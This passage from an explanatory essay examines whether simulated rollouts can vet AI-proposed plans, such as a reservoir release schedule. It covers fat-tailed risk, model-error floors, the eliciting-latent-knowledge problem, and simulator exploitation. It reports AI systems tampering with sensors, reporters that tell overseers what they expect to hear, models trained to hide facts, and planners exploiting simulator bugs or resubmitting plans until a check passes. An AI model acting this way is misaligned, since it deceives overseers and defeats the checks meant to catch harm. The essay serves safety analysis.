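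2. Nobody knows s. An analyst starts with a prior that allows every positive value of s, giving less weight to larger ones, and updates it on a limited number of observations.
3. To predict Y, the analyst averages the normal curves for all values of s that remain possible. The widest curves dominate far from the centre, so the prediction has a fat tail. It follows the Student-t distribution, whose tail falls as a power of Y. More data makes the power higher but never turns the fall into an exponential one.
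4. Utility, the measure of welfare, is C^(1 − η)/(1 − η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, this is −1/C, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In terms of Y, the loss grows exponentially as Y falls.
5. The expected loss adds up probability times loss. Far enough into the tail, an exponentially growing loss outweighs a probability that shrinks only as a power, so the sum has no limit.

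If the analyst knew s exactly, the probability in step 5 would shrink faster than the loss grows, and the expected loss would be finite. With any finite amount of data, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman expresses the result as the amount of consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future, which is also unlimited.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, the creator of DICE, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applied to much. He replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), a discussion draft, explains those conditions.

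One condition is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻²⁰. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention costs too much, so Nordhaus thinks the loss from ruin should be extremely large but finite.

For the expected loss to be infinite, the tail must also be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion, η. In a simplified version, Nordhaus assumes that the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to C^k. The expected loss is then finite if k is greater than η − 2. For example, it is finite with k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite with k = 1 and η = 3.5.

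Nordhaus then looked for such a tail in ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated index ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. He calculated that with an index of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. He also used ice-core data to argue that warming per doubling of carbon dioxide has an upper limit of about 12°C, which would rule out the kind of fat tail the theorem requires. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun".

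This is a convincing case against taking the infinity literally. The historical data are weaker evidence about the size of a global disaster, because a country in collapse could still trade with or get help from countries that weren't collapsing, and there would be no such countries if the whole world economy collapsed.

### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman largely gave up the infinity. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he called it "an absurd result" and listed several ways to get rid of it. He kept the practical warning that, although an analyst can always put a limit on the worst loss, the answer may then depend on where the limit is. He had defended this warning two years earlier by calling infinity a "side show".

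An example in his 2009 paper sets the limit through the value people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. At a value of 100, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin is worth about 1% of consumption, and at 1,000 it is worth about ten times as much. With η = 2, the higher value implies people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of ruin. By the same formula, the lower value implies 33%. Both answers are finite, but they would lead to very different policies, and no observation of past disasters can settle which value is right.

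Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, tested the argument in an integrated assessment model with fat-tailed inputs. According to Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Dietz capped losses at 99% of consumption. For a policy that stabilised greenhouse gases, the average social cost of carbon was $378 a tonne under one set of discounting assumptions and $224 under another. The US government's estimate from the same model was $43, but the comparison isn't exact because the government used a higher discount rate. Even with the cap, extreme outcomes had a large effect. The gap between $378 and $224 shows that discounting still mattered too, although Weitzman had suggested in 2009 that arguments about it might be secondary.

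### What they would advise

Nordhaus would keep using cost-benefit analysis and check whether rare events change the decision. His example is a building code that keeps houses 100 metres from an earthquake fault, based on an earthquake with a 1% chance each year. The analyst repeats the calculation for earthquakes with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the analysis is usable. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, no best distance exists. He adds that an extreme outcome may be irrelevant to a choice if no available policy can prevent it.

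Weitzman would also do the calculation, but would show policymakers how the answer changes under many assumptions about extremes and tell them plainly that it may not be robust. If they think a fat-tailed analysis and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right, he would advise them to lean towards the fat-tailed one. He compares them to a homeowner with two equally credible advisers who disagree about whether to buy fire insurance. The homeowner should buy it rather than toss a coin, because being wrongly uninsured costs much more than being wrongly insured.

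A river operator can do both by running the schedule with storms that occur once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years, under several assumptions about the tail. If the schedule passes under all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on the tail. If it passes only when the analyst leaves out the worst storms, the operator should treat the schedule as rejected until someone can justify leaving them out.

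The dismal theorem itself doesn't apply to the river, because the loss can't exceed the value of everything and everyone in the valley. Weitzman says a risk to one small part of society's assets has a natural limit. His warning applies more directly to the geoengineering schemes that Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI systems will design, because a mistake in one could affect the whole world.

### What a run of clean rollouts proves

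Suppose the operator simulates 1,000 independent years under the new schedule and no town floods. Let p be the model's yearly chance that a town floods. The chance of 1,000 clean years is (1 − p)^1000. With 95% confidence, the operator can rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.003, or 0.3%. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So after n clean rollouts, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

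A thousand clean rollouts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they only put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the chance of disaster. With the earlier figures of a $10 million gain and $5 billion of damage, a 0.3% chance would mean an expected loss of $15 million, more than the gain. The operator would need about 1,500 clean rollouts to bring the upper limit down to the break-even point of 1 in 500, and about three million to show that the chance is below one in a million.

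The rule also requires the rollouts to be independent. If they all reuse the same forty winters, they provide only forty winters of evidence about the weather. An error in the starting estimate of soil moisture will likewise affect every rollout that uses it.

Above all, the 0.3% applies only inside the model. A flood model in which levees never fail will produce clean rollouts however many times it is run, and researchers have measured a similar tendency to miss failures in some learned world models. Records of real winters don't have this problem, but they cover few winters. By the same rule, thirty winters without a disaster show only that the yearly chance is below about 10%.

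### The chance that the model is wrong

If a model gives a very low probability of disaster, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the total as

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument or model behind the estimate, and the bar means "given that it is". A risk assessment usually supplies only P(disaster | sound).

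Suppose a flood model puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. Engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that if it is, the schedule has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001.

That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. The total risk can't fall below the second product, so it would still be about one in 10,000 even if a more detailed simulation lowered the model's figure to one in a billion. More rollouts can't lower that minimum either. After about 30,000 clean rollouts, the rule of three already gives an upper limit of one in 10,000, so further rollouts add little.

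A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. These figures make a one-in-a-million chance of error in a flood model hard to believe, though neither measures the error rate of flood models.

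The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the river example, the theory might be wrong about how levees fail, the model might leave out a tributary, or the software might mix up metres and feet. Verifying the code mainly helps catch calculation errors. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and a fisherman died from the fallout.

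Particle colliders are a higher-stakes example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists estimated that the chance of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but people could only ever observe a universe in which their own planet had survived. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out and corrected the analysis. Their estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that when the collider started.

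According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No model is reliable enough for that number to represent the total risk.

An error could also mean the true risk is lower than the model's figure. But when that figure is one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. If the model's figure were 10%, a small chance of error would barely change it.

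Independent arguments can lower the floor. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gives reasons to expect that any black hole would decay, reasons why a stable one would not behave dangerously, and evidence from old stars that should already have been destroyed if such black holes were a threat. All of these would have to fail for the danger to be real. If the operator had a second flood model that also had a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the two models' errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be one in 10,000. If the chance of disaster when both were wrong was still 1%, the floor would fall to one in a million. Two models that used the same levee survey would not lower the floor this far, because an error in the survey would affect both.

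The operator can also compare the model's predictions for small floods with the historical record. A model that gets the frequency of small floods wrong is unlikely to be right about large ones, though accuracy on small floods doesn't prove accuracy on large ones.

The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of disaster if the model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest to estimate. In the river example, the floor of 1 in 10,000 is well below the break-even point of 1 in 500, so the schedule still passes. If the engineers had guessed 10% instead of 1% for both this chance and the chance that the model is wrong, the floor would be 1 in 100 and the schedule would fail. The operator has to make such a guess to use the formula, but can't use the formula to decide which guess is right.

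### Does the floor block every plan?

Any model could be wrong, so the floor might seem to rule out every plan with a bad enough worst case. In 2009, Weitzman similarly asked whether applying the precautionary message of his own theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". Critics asked whether the argument made by Ord and colleagues would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so would destroy the world.

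Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risks from AI and other technologies, adds that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because "doing nothing" is also an option.

On the river, refusing the new schedule means keeping the old one, which also depends on levees that could be weaker than anyone thinks. The operator should compare the unmodelled risk of both. Suppose the chance of an unmodelled disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year under the new schedule and 1 in 20,000 under the old one. The new schedule then adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, and if a disaster costs $5 billion, the extra expected loss is $250,000 a year. This is far less than the $10 million gain, so the floor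 doesn't block the plan. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, the extra expected loss would be $25 million a year, and the operator should refuse.

The comparison can also favour change. If engineers have begun to doubt a spillway gate that the old schedule relies on, keeping that schedule may be more dangerous than changing it, even if the gate works in the flood model.

But the risks of acting and not acting don't cancel out for every plan. The pencil reply works because neither option has a known way to cause a disaster. Fuller reservoirs can cause one in a known way, and the new schedule puts them in conditions for which the operator has no record. Weitzman made a similar distinction between genetically modified crops and climate change. He thought an ecological disaster from new crops was less likely because countless combinations of genes had already arisen in nature, whereas greenhouse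 gases may now be rising faster than at any other time in the Earth's history.

The floor also depends on whether people can reverse a plan, because an early correction lowers the chance that a flawed model leads to disaster. Weitzman notes that waiting and learning is a reasonable strategy for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which leave the air quickly. But about 40% of the peak increase in carbon dioxide over pre-industrial levels would remain after a thousand years without emissions. The reservoir operator's plan falls between these two cases, because the operator has time to release the extra water unless a large storm comes first.

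## Whether a judge can see the harm in a simulated outcome

Even if the flood model gets the storms and the levees right, someone still has to recognise a disaster in its results. The fourth premise is that the judge can do this.

### Three ways to miss a harm

The harm may be missing from the model. Water seeping under a levee can wash away soil until the levee collapses, but a flood model with no equation for seepage will show the levee standing. A better judge wouldn't help, because the simulation can't produce that collapse. The operator needs a different model or a separate inspection of the levee.

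The model may also calculate the harm but leave it out of the output. Suppose the flood model calculates the hourly water depth on every street, but its summary gives only the daily average level at each town's gauge. A three-hour surge that cuts off a hospital would not show up in that average. With a hand-built model this is easy to fix, since a hydrologist can add a line for the hospital road to the summary.

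A judge may also fail to recognise harm that the output does show. For example, the simulation may show the river dropping four metres in a day after a storm. This would worry a levee engineer, because a soaked bank can slump when the water supporting it drains away too fast, but most people would think the danger had passed.

Adding a line to the output works only if someone can find the right variable. In a learned world model, the internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, with nothing to mark which of them represent the hospital road.

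### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that would lead to highly rated videos. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

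The predicted video can be accurate whether or not the camera has been tampered with. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations, but the people rating the video can't see those calculations.

The same thing could happen on the river without a thief. When a levee breaks upstream, water spills onto the land behind it and the river falls at the towns downstream. A model trained to predict the towns' gauge readings could learn this pattern from past floods. Given a schedule that would break the upstream levee, it would correctly predict a low peak at every gauge, and a judge who saw only those predictions would approve. A planner searching for low peaks would favour such schedules.

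More gauges would help, just as more cameras would help in the vault. But Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a planner finds ways around them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

### Why honest answers are hard to train

To get answers, they would train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. The training questions come from easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can tell what happened. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge. However, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

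- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and can't be told apart using the training data. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistakes. After a theft that nobody could detect on video, the direct translator would report the diamond missing and the human simulator would report it safe.

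The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one strategy for telling an honest reporter from a human simulator. It compares two situations with the same predicted video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. Different answers would show that the reporter uses some information besides the video, but not that it uses information about the diamond.

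### Where the problem stands

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the problem is still open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that one natural approach, training that depends only on the AI system's behaviour, can't be guaranteed to produce honest answers. They define an honest answer as the one the system treats as most probable, given what it observes.

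If the graders make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs as well as possible will copy the graders, including their mistakes. Even if the graders make mistakes only outside training, training may produce a system that copies them. For example, an engineer might label code as correct or faulty. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's opinion, which will be wrong when the faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

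The second result shows only that training may go wrong. It assumes that the training method does not favor any one of several systems that perform equally well, whereas real training tends to find simpler solutions first. If translating is simpler than simulating a person, ordinary training might produce an honest reporter, but nobody could confirm this from its answers in easy cases. According to Friedl and colleagues, the results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. LawZero therefore can't treat correct answers in training as proof that its predictor will be honest about an untried reservoir schedule.

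The proof does not rule out looking inside the system, and most recent experiments do this. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes earlier work in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Reading the models' internal states consistently helped an auditor guess the fact, although the best methods used only the models' text.

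In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) came closer to building a general reporter by training a language model to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The trained model identified a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states, and a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These rates are far below the 80% of harmful schedules that the reservoir operator needed to catch, though guessing a word is harder than answering yes or no about a levee.

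Such readers also have faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training could leave them with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a way to reduce invented answers by asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that agree often enough. That wouldn't remove an error the reader makes every time. In the tests with secrets, the researchers could check the answer because they had planted the hidden fact, but nobody could check it for a levee break that no one had noticed.

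In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) kept imperfect graders but told the model how good each one was. In the river example, trainers might label some answers "graded by someone who saw two gauges" and others "graded by someone who saw twenty", then ask for an answer that would satisfy someone who saw everything. In their small experiment, a model checked users' one-digit sums, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong sums. When they described a grader who gave no credit for false agreement, the model agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the labels. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept the habit of false agreement. The experiment also involved no hidden facts, since anyone can check a one-digit sum.

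*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests an easier target, which is to tell whether the predictor expects the diamond to stay for the normal reasons or because someone will tamper with the cameras. An alarm for abnormal reasons would be enough for vetting, because the operator could refuse the plan without learning what was wrong. But new schedules are unusual by design, so the alarm might also go off for many harmless ones. According to a copy of ARC's homepage on the Longterm Wiki, ARC is now working on the more basic task of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

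### Judging advice after seeing its consequences

Judges can still do much better with simulated consequences than without them. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested showing raters a simulated outcome first, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

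Their main setting is an online shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and may also want the cheapest one. The chatbot has the specifications of three televisions and the customer doesn't, so the customer asks questions and then buys one or leaves. Buying a television without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable television scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so at most 1.

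During training, a large language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. Some chatbots learned from choices made right after the conversations, and others from choices made once the simulated customer knew whether the purchase met the requirement. The team then had 200 people go shopping with the finished chatbots, though no one received a real television:

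| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for vetting. When people had seen only the conversation, their ratings didn't show which chatbot was serving them badly. Without an outcome to look at, a rater has to predict one, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by claiming features the television doesn't have. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on those claims, so exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot. For the same reason, the reservoir operator should give the simulator only the releases, not the planner's description of its schedule.

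The simulated future also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues show that a judge who sees N correctly simulated steps misses at most a share γ^(N+1) of everything that could be at stake, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a judge who sees 30 days could miss up to 73%, and one who sees a year could miss up to 2.5%.

Using a weaker simulator lowered scores only slightly. In tests with simulated customers, the average outcome score was 0.18 when training used the large model as the simulator and 0.12 when it used the chatbot's own much smaller model, compared with −0.71 when training used immediate feedback. But the simulator mostly had to check whether a product had a feature, which is far easier than simulating a river for a year.

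Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to exploit the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the customer. This is only partly right, since the advice affects which television the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly listed one brand as 8K, training would reward the chatbot for recommending that brand. A reservoir planner has even more influence over the simulation, because its schedule is the simulator's input.

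In one of their failure cases, the output leaves out a harm. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three on offer had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 machine was suitable, and the customer bought it. Feedback of this kind covers only the item bought, so it would show that the purchase met the requirement but not that a cheaper machine did too. The river operator can avoid this by showing the judge simulated results for the old schedule and a few alternatives next to the proposed one.

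### Written rules instead of a judge

For some harms, a formal specification can replace the judge. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, for example that a robot must not collide with anything. A computer can apply such a rule to every hour of every rollout, and it won't miss a flood through fatigue, as a person might. The 1,500 simulated years that the operator needed contain about 550,000 days, more than any person could inspect.

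But a rule covers only the harms its writers thought of. If the operator's rule limits how close the river may come to the top of each levee, a schedule could satisfy it while holding back so much water in August that the river drops below a town's drinking-water intake. A person looking at a chart would probably notice that the river had almost run dry.

A general rule against causing harm would avoid the need for a list, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can choose something easier to measure, such as insurance claims, but a planner that minimizes claims may find plans that lower them without reducing harm. The schedule with the fewest claims, for example, might send the water towards people who have no insurance. Designers could instead try to learn the rule from people's choices, but several rules often fit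 the same choices, even with unlimited data.

Even a precise rule such as "no levee breaks" is hard to apply to a learned world model, because the verifier has to identify which of the model's internal numbers represent a broken levee. One option on the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues is to write the rule in logic and use neural networks to link its terms to physical states. Such a network does the same job as the reporter in the vault. If it is a human simulator, the rule will forbid only the levee breaks that a person would have noticed.

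The operator can apply rules to every rollout and have people look closely at a few dozen, including the strangest. This combination is much easier to test than the flood model, since a hydrologist can insert known harms into the simulated results and count how many the rules and the people catch. If they catch only 70 out of 100, the whole check falls short of the 80% the operator needed, even with a perfect flood model. The test probably overstates the share of harms they would catch in practice, because it leaves out harms that nobody has thought of.

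## Why the search for a good plan finds the simulator's errors

The fifth premise is that errors in the flood model did not lead the planner to select the plan. They can do so without anyone intending it, because a schedule can score well in simulation either by being good or by benefiting from a mistake in the model.

### The optimizer's curse

The simplest version of this effect is called the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine several options that all have a true value of exactly zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, then recommends the option with the highest estimate. No single estimate is biased, but the winner's estimate is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of options:

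| Options compared | Average excess in the winner's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to 10 options. The others follow from the formula in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) for the highest of n random draws.

The options don't have to be equally good. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that, with unbiased estimates, the winner never looks worse than it is on average:

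1. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best.
2. The winner's estimate minus the winner's true value is at least as large as the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option is truly better than the best.
3. That second difference is at least as large as the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option has a higher estimate than the winner.
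4. The last difference averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. The winner's excess therefore averages zero or more.

In the river example, this can make a fairly accurate model a poor check. Suppose that in a severe storm, every schedule the planner could propose would actually raise the river 10 centimetres above the top of a town's levee. The rule requires the simulated river to stay half a metre below the top, so a schedule passes only if the model underestimates the river's level by at least 60 centimetres. If the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, and are independent from one schedule to the next, about 1 schedule in 120 will pass. A planner that tries 100 schedules has a 56% chance of finding an unsafe schedule that passes, and a planner that tries 1,000 almost always finds one.

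Validation would show that this model is right on average and usually within about 25 centimetres. Because the planner doesn't choose schedules at random, that result may not hold for the ones it picks.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its true value. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a consultant pointed out the error, which came from their simulation.

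The curse is also weaker when schedules share an error. If the levee survey is 20 centimetres out, the model misjudges every schedule by about the same amount, so the error doesn't favour any of them. It can still cause a false pass, but searching harder won't make the error worse. A search picks out the errors that affect some schedules and not others.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate sceptically and combining it with what the analyst expected beforehand. If the true values of schedules vary about as much as the model's errors do, the analyst should move each estimate halfway towards the average value. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. For the river, these would come from ordinary schedules, but the planner may be proposing something quite different.

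The table is also based on errors with thin tails, so the excess grows slowly as the search gets larger. If the errors had a fat tail with an index of 2, searching a hundred times as many schedules would make the largest error about ten times as big.

### Exploits in hand-built simulators

The optimizer's curse describes a choice from a fixed list, but most planners also create new plans by varying the ones that scored well. If a schedule scores well because of an error in the model, some of its variations will benefit from the error even more.

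Researchers have seen this happen since at least the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from evolutionary search, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring designs, varies them at random and repeats. In 1994, Karl Sims used this method to produce simulated swimming creatures. His simulator calculated movement in small time steps, with errors that built up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors gave them energy that should not have existed, and they moved through the water at high speed. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together, which set off a bug that threw them into the air.

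In a 1997 case closer to plan vetting, an engineer named Feldt used evolutionary search to design software for the cable system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search almost immediately found designs that scored nearly perfectly, even for heavy bombers. These designs applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. A vetting rule that limited the force on the pilot would have passed these designs, even though they applied the most force.

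Fixing one exploit doesn't show that no others remain. In another project, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, hoping to find new low-energy structures. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

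*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a similar story about AI agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. At first the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the playground, the seekers learned to stand on boxes and ride them over the hiders' defences, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it would go through the wall and out of the game.

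Before relying on the flood model, an operator can look for its errors by running a search against it and having hydrologists inspect the highest-scoring schedules. Feldt's results led to methods of testing software this way. Many of the known exploits were easy to recognise because they looked absurd, but a river that is 60 centimetres too low in one simulated storm looks normal.

### Exploits in learned models

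Learned models have no explicitly written laws of physics, and their errors can be large wherever training data are sparse. In the best-known case, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of random play in a version of the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the player tries to survive for up to 2,100 time steps. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

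In early experiments the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved so that it went out. None of this worked in the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how much randomness the model added to its predictions, and it made a large difference:

| Temperature | Average survival in the model (steps) | Average survival in the real game (steps) |
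|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives for about 210 steps, so the agent with the best simulated score did no better in the real game than random play. A check that relied on simulated scores would have chosen it over the agent that did best in the real game. Extra randomness helped because an exploit is harder to use when the model doesn't respond the same way each time.

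Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the failure. The model was wrong about situations unlike those in its training data, and the agent moved into them. The agent could also read the model's internal state, which made it easier to find ways of manipulating the model. The river operator can avoid the second problem by giving the planner no access to the flood model's internal calculations.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) found in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that policies trained in a learned model tend to exploit regions where the model had too little data. Where nothing has corrected the model, some of its predictions will be much too optimistic, and an optimizer moves towards those. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from.

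People can spot some of these errors if asked the right question. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze whose model lets an agent pass through walls. A person asked which of two routes is better may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic. A judge in a vetting procedure should likewise ask whether a simulated year is believable before asking whether its results are acceptable. This check works for errors like passing through walls, but much less well for errors in water levels.

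### Recent evidence on both sides

Newer models are far more detailed, but the problem remains. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms inside a video model that sometimes showed a successful grasp when the same movements failed in reality. Rewarding these false successes teaches the robot to exploit the model's errors. As the robot's behaviour changes, it also becomes less like the recordings used to train the model, which makes the model's predictions worse.

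Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by starting some imagined runs close to the decisive moment, which left fewer steps for errors to build up, and by retraining the model partway through on recordings of the improved policy. Across three tasks on one real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 51% to 80%, compared with 64.5% for an earlier method without these controls. On a second, less precise arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for the earlier method.

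Training in a flawed model can still improve a robot's real performance, but the same model may score the finished policy too highly. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates in learned models with those in a conventional simulator and found that two of the learned models systematically overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, the policies a check most needs to reject.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) provides the best evidence that exploitation can stay small. The version tested for this planned 15 steps ahead in a learned model and replanned after every action. When the task was to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, the total reward predicted by the model was close to the actual total. Spieler and Behnke think 15 steps was probably too short for much exploitation and that constant replanning may have corrected errors.

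The test covered one task and three training runs, and the planner searched very little. It compared five candidate plans at each step and used the model 75 times, whereas two rival methods used it 120,000 times. Under the optimizer's curse, so little searching should by itself produce a smaller gap, although the policy that suggested the candidates was also trained inside the model. In the paper's other experiments, longer horizons or more rounds of optimization sometimes made performance worse, possibly because of errors in the model, so the result may not apply to a year-long schedule.

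### Submitting a plan once

In most of these cases, the planner searched inside the same model that scored its plans, but vetting can use a separate model. Suppose the planner develops its schedule with its own river model, never has access to the operator's flood model, and submits one schedule. Even if it tries a thousand schedules first, its search favors those that benefit from errors in its own model. If the flood model's errors are unrelated to those errors, the chance of a false pass in the levee example is still about 1 in 120.

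An independent check is very useful because it can expose the errors that made the schedule look good to the planner. Wang and colleagues likewise say that the value of a model's evaluation as evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. Even with an independent check, the first premise can still fail if the new schedule puts the reservoirs in conditions the flood model has never matched, because the model's errors may then be much larger than 25 centimetres.

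### Submitting it twenty times

Selection returns if the planner can revise a refused plan and submit it again. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of harmful plans, and each revision is still harmful but gets a fresh, independent chance of slipping through. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a check wrongly passes 5% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan passes is 23% after 5 attempts, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60. To keep that chance at 5% over 20 attempts, the check could wrongly pass only about 0.26% of harmful plans.

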